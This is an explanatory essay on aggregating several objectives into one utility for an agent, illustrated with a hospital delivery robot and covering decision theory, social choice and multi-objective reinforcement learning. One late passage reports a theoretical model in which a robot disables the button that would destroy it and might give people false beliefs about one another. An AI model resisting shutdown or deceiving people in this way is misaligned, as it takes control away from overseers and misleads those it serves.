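# Combining several objectives into one utility function for an agent: required properties, main schemes and their use in robots near people

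## Objectives, utilities and aggregation functions

An agent with several objectives needs a rule for ranking its options overall. For example, a hospital delivery robot should bring medicines to the ward quickly, but it should not hurt or frighten the people it meets on the way, and these aims can conflict. An aggregation function is a rule that combines an option's scores on the separate objectives into one number, and the agent takes the option with the highest number. Many such functions exist, and they often rank the same options differently, so the choice of function determines how the agent trades one objective against another.

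Combining several objectives into one utility function has roots in decision analysis. *Multiattribute Utility Theory (MAUT)* (Dyer, 2016) describes Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) as the classic book on the subject. Social choice theory studies how to merge many people's preferences into one collective ranking, a problem with the same structure but with voters in place of objectives. The most recent line of work is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from several reward signals at once.

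### From attributes to a score vector

An objective is something the agent is to achieve or avoid. An attribute is a quantity that measures how far an option achieves that objective. The chapter *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007) distinguishes the two because an analysis of the options needs an attribute for every objective. For the hospital robot, safety is an objective, and the smallest distance the robot keeps from any person is an attribute. Completing the delivery is another objective, measured by delivery time. An attribute can measure its objective poorly. For example, a robot that never comes within a metre of anyone may still frighten a patient by rounding a corner at speed.

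Objectives measured in different units, such as metres and seconds, cannot be added directly. Analysts can sometimes convert everything into money, but *Multiple Objective Decision Making* (2015) cites national defence as a field where this fails, since no market sets a price for a unit of deterrence. They then need a method that handles different units and accounts for both the relative importance of the objectives and the importance of small changes within each one. They usually give each objective its own utility function, which converts a level of the attribute into a score, here from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The function need not be linear, since an extra half metre of room matters a good deal to someone the robot would otherwise brush against but hardly at all to someone at the far end of the corridor.

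An option's score vector lists its scores in a fixed order. In *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, Raiffa (1969) described each alternative this way, as a sequence of numbers whose i-th entry is its score on the i-th attribute.

Suppose, then, that the robot meets several people in a corridor and has three options. It can drive on at full speed (Fast), slow down and steer around them (Moderate), or stop until they have gone by (Wait). With safety first and task second, and with invented numbers that keep the arithmetic short, the score vectors are:

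- Fast: (0.3, 1.0)
- Moderate: (0.6, 0.6)
- Wait: (1.0, 0.1)

Pareto dominance compares options without an aggregation function. Option a Pareto-dominates option b if a is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, or in symbols, aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every objective i and aⱼ > bⱼ for some objective j. If the robot had a fourth option with scores (0.5, 0.5), Moderate would dominate it, and someone who cares only about these two objectives would have no reason to pick it. None of the original three options dominates another, because Fast is best on the task and worst on safety, Wait is the reverse, and Moderate lies between them on both. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that, in general, score vectors give only a partial ordering, and finding the best option requires further information about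 how to weigh or prioritise the objectives.

### Same scores, different choices

An aggregation function f takes a score vector (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one real number. Reinforcement-learning researchers call it a scalarisation function or a utility function. The second name is confusing because decision analysts use it for the score on a single objective. A rule that produces a ranking without assigning numbers is an aggregation rule.

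Two functions and one rule lead to three different choices in the corridor case. The equal-weight sum is half the safety score plus half the task score. The product multiplies the two scores. Safety-first priority ranks the options by safety and uses the task score only to break ties.

| Option | Safety | Task | Equal-weight sum | Product | Safety-first rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 (highest) | 0.30 | 3 |
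| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 (highest) | 2 |
| Wait | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1 |

The robot drives on under the sum, slows down under the product and stops under the priority rule, although the corridor, the people and the robot's sensors are the same in every column. A designer who adds up the scores because that is simplest has therefore already decided how the robot will treat the people in front of it.

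Hayes and colleagues object to the usual way of combining objectives, in which an engineer assigns rewards and penalties, trains the agent, and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer sees only a few combinations, so the result may be far from the best one available. The engineer is also guessing at trade-offs that somebody else should decide, such as the government in their example of a water reservoir. They cite two studies on controlling a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study combined the two aims into one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several aggregation functions and found better policies.

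They also argue for keeping the separate scores on record after combining them. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. A robot with only a single number can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have made damage to the vase very unlikely but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner could then investigate whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, or estimated it correctly but used an aggregation function that gave far too much weight to a harmless bump.

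### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The table treats each option as if it led to one certain result. Real corridors are less obliging: at full speed the robot will mostly get through without incident and now and then clip somebody's elbow. Decision theorists model such an option as a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

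EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

This average is meaningful only if the utilities show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Choosing by expected utility therefore requires some way to determine the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

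John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a mathematician and an economist, showed in the 1940s that preferences between lotteries can supply them. Their theorem rests on four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
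4. Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble that yields A with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as one that yields B with probability p and otherwise C, whatever C may be.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, assigning one real number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

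The proof constructs the utility function, at least when there are finitely many outcomes. It assigns the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. The outcome's utility is this p. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers a higher chance. If the robot's task scores came from this procedure, Moderate's 0.6 would mean that, with safety held fixed, the hospital is indifferent between Moderate's delivery time and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the fastest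 delivery and a 40 per cent chance of the slowest.

The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. If u represents the preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays whose utilities are 0, 3/4 and 1, but could equally be 1, 4 and 5. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes but describe the same temperatures. One person's utilities therefore cannot be compared with another's without an added assumption that links the scales.

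The same gap exists between objectives if each utility comes from its own separate set of gambles. Doubling all the safety scores, which the theorem allows, makes the plain sum of the two scores 1.6 for Fast, 1.8 for Moderate and 2.1 for Wait, so Wait wins. Doubling doesn't change the ranking by product, but shifting the zero can. If 1 is added to every task score, Wait also has the highest product, at 1.1, compared with 0.96 for Moderate and 0.6 for Fast. Even when both objectives are scored from 0 to 1, the choice of what counts as 0 and what counts as 1 can decide what the robot does.

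The theorem also does not specify an aggregation function. It assigns a utility to each outcome as a whole, such as "medicine two minutes late, nobody startled", without specifying how that utility depends on a safety score and a task score. Adding the two scores is correct only if preferences meet a further condition of independence between the objectives.

Each axiom has critics, and some of their doubts matter more than others for an agent with several objectives. Completeness, which requires the agent to be able to compare any two options, is less obvious when the options differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Transitivity is easier to defend. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C should be willing to pay a little to trade A for B, B for C and C for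 A, and would end up with the original option and less money.

Many people's choices violate independence in a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. When one of 100 tickets is drawn at random, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 tickets that pay $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. The two choices differ only in the payoff of 66 tickets, which is the same for both options within each choice. Independence implies that this payoff should not affect which option a person prefers, so no utility function fits both preferences.

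Continuity is the axiom that needs the most scrutiny where safety is at stake. It implies that some small enough chance of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people reject this when it is stated directly, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which suggests that they do trade tiny risks of death for small gains and merely dislike the description. This does not prove that a robot's designers must make the same trade on other people's behalf. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that continuity is the axiom that makes a single number sufficient; without it, utilities may have to be lists compared in order of priority.

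### Across objectives, across chance, across time

A robot in a corridor does not choose once. It sets its speed and heading again many times a second, and what it does now affects where it can go next. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

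R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward received ten steps later counts for about a third as much as the same reward received now. With several objectives, each reward r is a vector with one entry per objective, and so is the return.

"Aggregation" can refer to three operations. Adding up the rewards of a run aggregates across time. Taking the expected value over all the ways a run might go aggregates across chance. Applying f to a score vector aggregates across objectives. People often confuse the three, and two of them can be hidden in a single number. For example, Fast's safety score of 0.3 might be the average over a thousand passes down the corridor, where the score for each pass is a sum over many moments.

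The order of operations is also a choice. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes the two usual arrangements, which both add up rewards over time first. Scalarised expected return (SER) then averages each objective's return across possible runs and aggregates the averages, giving f(E[R]). Expected scalarised return (ESR) instead aggregates the returns within each possible run and then averages the results, giving E[f(R)]. The two are always equal when f is a weighted sum, but they can differ when f is non-linear, such as a product, and the best policy may then differ too.

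The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward. This suggests that several objectives need no special treatment. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, read the hypothesis as a claim that problems with several objectives can be converted into problems with one reward, since a traffic system clearly has both delays and throughput to consider. To convert a problem, one first picks an aggregation function, then constructs a single-reward problem in which every policy's expected return equals its aggregated score.

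In practice, the first step fails when nobody can state the trade-off in advance, for example when a committee must put a value on a view that a new railway line would spoil. People find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to put weights on hypothetical ones. The second step can fail when the function is non-linear, because the aggregated return may then no longer be a sum of rewards from each time step, and the standard methods for finding a good policy depend on that sum. Including more of the history in the state can sometimes restore the sum, but the number of states may then grow until the problem is too large to solve.

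## Properties required of an aggregation function

In the corridor, the robot's choice was Fast under the equal-weight sum, Moderate under the product and Wait under safety-first priority. The robot will also apply its rule in situations nobody has checked, so an answer that looks right in the corridor is not enough reason to choose a rule. Economists and decision theorists therefore list properties that a good rule should have, then prove which rules have them. Most of this work belongs to social choice theory, and some of the properties are much easier to defend when a rule combines the preferences of several people than when it combines objectives.

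### Seven properties

Strict monotonicity, which economists also call strong Pareto, requires an option to rank higher than any option it Pareto-dominates. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) compares it with weak Pareto, under which an option must rank higher only if it is better on every objective. Maximin, which chooses the option whose worst score is highest, satisfies only the weak version. If safety is stuck at 0.3, maximin treats task scores of 0.4 and 1.0 as equally good, so the robot may perform the task worse than it could with no gain in safety. Strict monotonicity also rules out what philosophers call levelling down, which is making the better-off worse off for the sake of equality without helping anyone. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) draws this connection.

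Continuity requires that if one option is strictly better than another, it stays better when all the scores change by a small enough amount. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of the same name concerns gambles rather than scores. Robots need continuity because their sensors are noisy. Lexicographic orders, such as safety-first priority, violate it. With the safety score listed first, (0.600, 1.0) beats (0.600, 0.1), but the second option wins if its safety score rises to 0.601. A one-centimetre error in a distance reading can therefore switch the robot between driving and standing still. When scores can take any value in an interval, no real-valued function reproduces a lexicographic order, so such an order is an aggregation rule but not an aggregation function.

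Symmetry means that swapping scores between objectives does not change the utility. This is hard to object to when the objectives belong to different people, since nobody should count for more because of their place in a list. It is more contentious when the objectives are safety and task. Swapping Fast's scores gives (1.0, 0.3), which dominates Wait's (1.0, 0.1), so any rule that is both symmetric and strictly monotone must rank Fast above Wait, which many designers would reject. A designer who thinks the robot should stop in this corridor has to treat the two objectives differently, for example by giving them unequal weights or putting safety first.

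Separability means that objectives on which two options score the same do not affect how the options compare. A designer can then set the trade-off between speed and comfort once, rather than for every battery level. Maximin also lacks this property. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, compares the vectors (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5), which tie under maximin because the worst score in each is 1. If the shared score rises by 10, the worst scores become 7 and 3, and the first vector ranks higher. Endriss adds that separability is more demanding than it looks and that we may not always want it. A robot with an almost empty battery might have good reason to trade comfort for speed at a different rate.

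Units and zero points are often arbitrary, so changing either for one objective should ideally leave the ranking the same. Endriss treats independence of the unit and independence of the zero point as separate properties. Of the two, the sum has only independence of the zero point, which is why doubling the safety scores changed the winner. The product has only independence of the unit, and adding 1 to the task scores changed its winner. Maximin has neither property, but applying the same increasing function to every score on every objective does not change its ranking. Lexicographic order has both, since it uses only the order of the scores within each objective.

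Aversion to imbalance is usually expressed as the Pigou–Dalton principle, which Pigou (1912) and Dalton (1920) proposed for incomes. It requires that moving some score from a higher objective to a lower one count as an improvement if the total stays the same and the gap narrows. The sum violates this principle because (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6) both add up to 1.2, but it satisfies a weaker version in which the transfer must not make things worse. Hammond equity goes much further by dropping the condition that the total stays the same, so it doesn't matter how much the higher score loses. For example, it requires (0.31, 0.32) to be at least as good as (0.30, 1.00).

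People can easily misjudge which rules penalize imbalance. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) corrects an earlier claim that a published welfare function satisfies the Pigou–Dalton condition. The function satisfies it only when there are two people. Applying the condition to objectives first requires comparable scales, because moving 0.1 from the task score to the safety score makes sense only if a tenth of a point is worth the same on both.

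Finally, a designer may want to limit compensation, so that no gain on one objective makes up for certain losses on another. For example, few people think that a robot's punctuality can make up for running into a patient. The sum has no such limit. Capping the scores at 1 also caps compensation, but this limit comes from the scale rather than the sum, and it does not prevent Fast from beating Wait. The product limits compensation only at zero, since a single zero score makes the total zero whatever the other scores are. When all scores are above zero, doubling one always makes up for halving another.

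The table covers positive scores with no upper limit. If a score can be zero, the product also loses strict monotonicity and separability, because one zero makes the product zero whatever the other scores are.

| Property | Equal-weight sum | Product | Safety-first lexicographic order | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: raising any score but the worst changes nothing |
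| Continuity | Yes | Yes | No: a tiny safety difference overrides any task difference | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | No: safety always comes first | Yes |
| Separability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: a low shared score hides the other differences |
| Invariance to one objective's unit | No: doubling the scores doubles their influence | Yes | Yes | No: another score may become the worst |
| Invariance to one objective's zero | Yes | No: adding a constant changes the ratios | Yes | No: another score may become the worst |
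| Pigou–Dalton (strict) | No: a transfer leaves the total unchanged | Yes | No: moving score from safety to task always lowers the rank | No: transfers above the worst score change nothing |
| Limits on compensation | No: a large enough gain offsets any loss | No: doubling one score offsets halving another | Yes, for losses of safety | Yes |

### Separability and the sum of transformed scores

The economist Gérard Debreu proved the central theorem in 1959. Suppose a ranking of score vectors is complete, transitive, continuous, strictly monotone and separable, and that there are at least three objectives. Then there are continuous, strictly increasing functions f₁, …, fₙ such that one option ranks above another exactly when it has the higher value of

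f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

If the ranking is also symmetric, a single function f serves for every objective.

The proof uses one objective as a ruler for another. If the objectives are safety, task and battery, a fall in safety from 1.0 to 0.93 might exactly cancel a small step up in the task score, say from 0.4 to 0.5. A further fall from 0.93 to some lower level cancels the same task step again, and so on down the scale. These safety levels mark intervals of equal worth, so f₁ can change by one unit from each mark to the next. Separability keeps the marks in place when the battery level changes, and with a third objective it also makes rulers built on different objectives agree. Smaller and smaller task steps then fill in the whole curve of f₁.

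The theorem allows the product of positive scores as well as their sum, since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. It excludes rules in which one objective changes how two others trade off. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) lists only monotonicity, symmetry and continuity for this step, but separability is also needed. For example, the sum of three scores plus the lowest of them has all three listed properties. When the third score is 0, this rule ranks the pair (0.2, 0.9) above (0.5, 0.5), by 1.1 to 1.0. When the third score is 1, it ranks the first pair below the second, by 2.3 to 2.5, a reversal that no sum of transformed scores can produce.

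The requirement of at least three objectives matters for the corridor, which has only two, safety and task. With two objectives, separability adds nothing to monotonicity, because if two options have the same task score, the safer one already ranks higher by monotonicity. Adding the lower of the two scores to their sum then gives a function that meets every other condition, but no sum of transformed scores produces the same ranking. A designer with two objectives therefore needs a further argument for adding scores. One such argument starts from preferences over lotteries. Bossert and Peters (1998), in *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice*, derive both a sum and a product this way, from different conditions on how the decision-maker judges gambles on each attribute.

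### Common rescaling and the power family

Debreu's theorem leaves the shape of f open. Suppose now that the ranking is symmetric and must also stay the same whenever someone multiplies all the scores by the same positive number. The function f is unique apart from its unit and zero, so f(αx) must equal a·f(x) + b, where a and b depend only on α. The only continuous increasing functions of a positive score that meet this requirement are, up to unit and zero,

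- xᵖ for p > 0
- ln x, the case p = 0
- −xᵖ for p < 0

Economists call this result the Debreu–Gorman theorem. Adding logarithms ranks options exactly as multiplying the scores does, so the product is the case p = 0. Cousins adds two further axioms, which fix the units of the result, and obtains the power mean itself:

Mₚ(x) = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For the three options in the corridor the values are:

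| p | Name | Fast | Moderate | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The choice changes from Fast to Moderate at a value of p just above one half. Wait is never chosen, because every member of the family is symmetric. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) describes a weighted version of the family, based on weighted versions of the axioms, that can treat safety and task differently.

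The strict Pigou–Dalton principle requires p < 1, and its weaker version also admits p = 1. Maximin is the limit of the family as p approaches −∞, but it is not a full member because it is not strictly monotonic. Negative values of p deserve more attention than they usually get. For example, under the harmonic mean (p = −1), an option that scores 0.6 on both safety and task has a mean of 0.6. If its safety score falls to 0.3, no task score can bring the mean back to 0.6, because 1/0.3 already equals 1/0.6 + 1/0.6. For positive scores, the harmonic mean has every property in the table of schemes except invariance to changes in one objective's unit and zero point.

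That exception is unavoidable. Endriss reports that among symmetric, separable rules that satisfy Pigou–Dalton and never reverse a ranking that is the same on every objective, essentially only the product is unaffected by independent changes to the objectives' units. The product does not limit compensation when all scores are above zero. A designer who wants such a limit must therefore be able to say how many task points a safety point is worth.

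Cousins notes two further difficulties. The first is that designers often measure harm, to be minimised, instead of benefit, and they cannot simply negate it because nearly every member of the family needs non-negative inputs. For harms, the averse range is p ≥ 1, and the resulting rules match those for benefits only for the sum and the worst case. The second is that the geometric mean is hard to estimate from data, because a small error in a score near zero can change the product greatly. For example, mistaking a safety score of 0.01 for 0.02 doubles it.

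Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that if the scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and the total must be one too, Harsanyi's theorem allows only a weighted sum (p = 1).

### A derivation for a robot among several people

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, apply this method to a robot that acts among several people without knowing what any of them wants. The robot considers each person's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, instead of estimating their utility. It has a model of how the world changes and of how each person would act given each goal they might have. Heitzig and Potham build the robot's objective in five steps, each of which combines many numbers into one.

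The robot starts with one person and one goal. The capability C is 1 once the person has attained the goal and 0 if they have no chance of attaining it. In between, it must depend continuously on the capabilities in the states that may come next, must increase with them, and must satisfy an independence condition like the one for lotteries. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then forces the form C = F(E[f(C′)]), where C′ is the capability in the next state, E is the average over chance, and F and f are increasing functions. No axiom that Heitzig and Potham are willing to defend goes further. They call the next move "a pragmatic choice" and take the simplest functions available, which give

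C = γE[C′], with γ between 0 and 1

This makes C the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay.

The next step combines one person's goals. Heitzig and Potham require the result to treat all goals alike, to be continuous, strictly increasing and separable, and to stay the same when someone adds an unreachable goal to the list. By Debreu's theorem it is a sum of transformed capabilities. If delaying everything equally must not change the ranking, the transformation must come from the power family, because a delay multiplies every capability by the same factor. Logarithms and negative powers drop out, since they have no value at a capability of 0. Two more axioms complete the formula. One turns Pigou–Dalton upside down, so that a person gains power when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. The other says that the powers a person has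 in two unconnected situations add up. The result is

I = log₂ Σ Cᶻ, with z > 1

Heitzig and Potham suggest z = 2, partly for symmetry. Someone who can bring about any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. With z = 2, someone has −log₂ k bits if one of k outcomes comes about at random whatever they do. Heitzig and Potham present z = 2 as a natural choice and do not derive it from the axioms.

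The third step combines people, and here the ordinary Pigou–Dalton principle returns. Power is now a logarithm, so an equal delay subtracts the same amount from everyone's power instead of multiplying it by the same factor. Invariance to a common shift leads to exponential functions where invariance to a common factor led to powers. A further axiom says that adding an all-powerful person to the group must not change the total. With symmetry between people, separability and the additivity axiom for a single person, this gives

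P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), with ξ > 0

where the sum runs over everyone present. Measured in the effective number of goals a person can attain, which is 2ᴵ, this is the power family with p = −ξ.

The axiom about the all-powerful person already excludes the alternatives to this form, because their terms grow without bound as power grows. Heitzig and Potham therefore don't need to invoke inequality aversion or a limit on trade-offs between people to pick it out. Anyone who accepts that innocent-looking axiom alongside the others has accepted a strong aversion to inequality, and Heitzig and Potham calculate how strong. Suppose everybody has one bit of power, for instance because each can reach either of two rooms, and the robot parks where one person can now only stay put. No increase in the power of k others makes up for that lost bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is three people at ξ = 2 and seven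 at ξ = 3.

The fourth step adds up over time. Separability, together with the condition that an identical first moment must not affect how two futures compare, forces a discounted sum. Invariance to common shifts allows three versions of it, which are indifferent to swings in power over time, averse to them or in favour of them. Heitzig and Potham choose the averse one:

T = −log₂ Σ δᵗ 2^(−ηP), with η > 0 and δ between 0 and 1

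where t counts the moments from now. They present this as a choice about what the robot should have an incentive to do. But one of their axioms says that adding a final moment of unlimited power for everyone must change nothing, and this seems to exclude the other two versions by the same argument as in the third step.

The last step is to combine possible futures. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem again allows three versions, but here no axiom determines which to use. Heitzig and Potham choose aversion to uncertainty, L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)] with ρ > 0. The robot can calculate L recursively from one state to the next only if ρ = 1. Their reasons for combining people before time are mostly pragmatic. Combining time first would mean calculating each person's power over a lifetime and then combining the lifetimes, which gives a different formula.

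The axioms fix the formula but do not guarantee that people will like the resulting behaviour. In one of Heitzig and Potham's small models, a robot that expects people to make mistakes 10 per cent of the time asks once for confirmation before it obeys. In another, the robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because its permanent loss would leave the person with less power. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a robot might give people false beliefs about one another when this raises their total power. All of this is theoretical, and they leave experiments to a companion paper.

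### What is left when scores are only rankings

Every rule so far, apart from lexicographic order, compares scores across objectives in some way. Suppose this is impossible, and each objective supplies only a ranking of the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied this problem for voters in 1950. With objectives in place of voters and at least three options, his conditions are:

1. The rule works for any combination of rankings, and the overall ranking is always complete and transitive.
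2. If every objective ranks a above b, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall ranking of a and b depends only on how each objective ranks a and b, and not on any other option.

Arrow proved that whenever these conditions hold, one objective overrides all the others, so if it ranks a above b, the overall ranking does too.

A choice between three routes to the ward shows why. From best to worst, the routes rank corridor, lift, courtyard for safety; lift, courtyard, corridor for speed; and courtyard, corridor, lift for quiet. Majority voting produces a cycle because corridor beats lift, lift beats courtyard and courtyard beats corridor, each by two to one. Now suppose the overall ranking always follows safety and speed when the two agree. It must then put lift above courtyard. If it also puts corridor above courtyard, it follows safety against both other objectives. If it does not, courtyard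 is at least as good as corridor, so lift is above corridor and the ranking follows speed against both other objectives. In either case, one objective determines the order of a pair of routes, and a further argument extends this to every pair. The same reasoning reduces any larger group of objectives to a single one.

Safety-first lexicographic order satisfies all three conditions, with safety as the deciding objective. Many safety proposals use this order, and it has a formal basis, because Arrow's conditions allow only rules of this general kind when the objectives' scores cannot be compared with one another.

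Replacing the rankings with utilities does not help by itself. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds when each objective's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has its own unit and zero, as it does if each comes from a separate set of gambles. The way out is to compare the scores across objectives. Sen and later Kevin Roberts worked out which comparisons permit which rules, and Endriss states the corresponding invariance properties. For rules that are symmetric and separable where possible, the picture is roughly this:

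| Changes that must not affect the ranking | Comparisons that still make sense | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing function, different for each objective | Order within one objective | One objective decides |
| A separate unit and zero for each objective | Relative sizes of gaps within one objective | One objective decides |
| A separate unit for each objective, zero fixed | Percentage changes across objectives | Product |
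| A separate zero for each objective, unit shared | Gaps across objectives | Sum |
| One increasing function for all objectives | Levels across objectives | Maximin, and its refinement that breaks ties by the next-worst score |
| One unit for all objectives, zero fixed | Levels, gaps and ratios across objectives | The whole power family |

A designer can read the table from right to left. Multiplying scores requires defining what a score of zero means on each objective. Adding them requires a common unit, which the elicitation of weights supplies. Maximin requires a judgement that, for example, 0.3 on safety is worse than 0.4 on the task, but not by how much. Such judgements are controversial for voters, because no one has the authority to make the comparison for all of them. A hospital that buys a delivery robot can at least ask the people responsible for it to make these judgements.

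### Eckersley's argument against fixed utility functions

Some impossibility theorems hold even when everything is comparable. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Eckersley sets Arrow's theorem aside because its constraints may not apply to AI systems, and turns to population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of wellbeing. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several plausible principles in this field cannot all hold. In the simplest case, we start with a group of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding a great many people whose lives are barely worth living does not make things worse. A population of the same total size, in which everyone is equally well off at just above the level of the added people, is at least as good as that one. Raising everyone's wellbeing by a small amount is then a clear improvement.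 The resulting huge population, whose lives are still barely worth living, is therefore better than the original happy group. Yet most people believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of that kind. These four judgements form a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy them all.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a fixed utility function, because any such function would violate at least one strong moral conviction. He attributes this to competition between objectives, in this case total wellbeing, average wellbeing and the avoidance of suffering. He expects similar problems with almost any set of competing objectives, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness.

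Eckersley considers several replies. The first is that present systems make only small decisions, but he points out that medical and bureaucratic systems already make such trade-offs. The second is that the machine could learn its objective from people. If it still learns a complete ranking, however, the contradictions remain, and they will appear in the choices of the people who supervise it. The third is to look harder for a good trade-off, such as a fixed exchange rate, or a softened minimum that gives priority to the lowest score without ignoring the rest. Eckersley answers that the theorems still apply to all of these, and that an exchange rate between a total and an average fails as the population grows. The last reply is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as the philosopher Michael Huemer did in 2008 when he defended preferring the huge population. Eckersley thinks it irresponsible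 to build such a view into a machine while there is so little agreement about it.

He proposes making the objective uncertain. One version lets the machine treat some pairs of options as incomparable. He proves that at least two judgements in the circle must then be left open, because if all but one hold, transitivity forces a result that contradicts the remaining one. The other version assigns a probability to one option being better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one judgement in the circle, so the probabilities of violating each judgement must add up to at least 1. With four judgements, at least one must have a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated.

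*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts Eckersley among the critics of the assumptions about preferences that underlie much alignment research. His theorems support caution about systems that affect who will exist. The case for extending them to ordinary robots is weaker, since he expects the extension to hold but does not prove it. A delivery robot, for example, has a fixed list of objectives, and their equal-weight sum ranks every possible score vector without cycles. The sum is also continuous, strictly monotone and separable. A contradiction arises only if the designers also hold particular judgements that form a cycle, and nobody has shown that they must hold such judgements.

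Uncertainty also leaves open what the robot should do. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a better option, but he admits that none is ideal. In the corridor, doing nothing means choosing Wait. A robot that stops whenever it finds its options incomparable therefore in effect ranks Wait first in all those cases, which delays medicines for the patients on the ward.

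## Additive aggregation and the meaning of its weights

A weighted sum multiplies the score on each objective by a weight and adds up the results:

U = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, uᵢ is the utility function that converts this level into a score from 0 to 1, and the weights are positive numbers that add up to 1. The equal-weight sum that chose Fast in the corridor sets both weights to 0.5. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls additive functions by far the most popular way to combine objectives in sequential decision problems. Much of this popularity comes from convenience. Adding is correct only if the preferences of the people the robot acts for meet specific conditions, which are stricter when outcomes are uncertain.

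### When outcomes are certain

When outcomes are certain, the condition for an additive utility function is mutual preferential independence, the decision analysts' term for the separability condition in Debreu's theorem. For every group of attributes, preferences among options that differ only within that group must not depend on the values of the other attributes.

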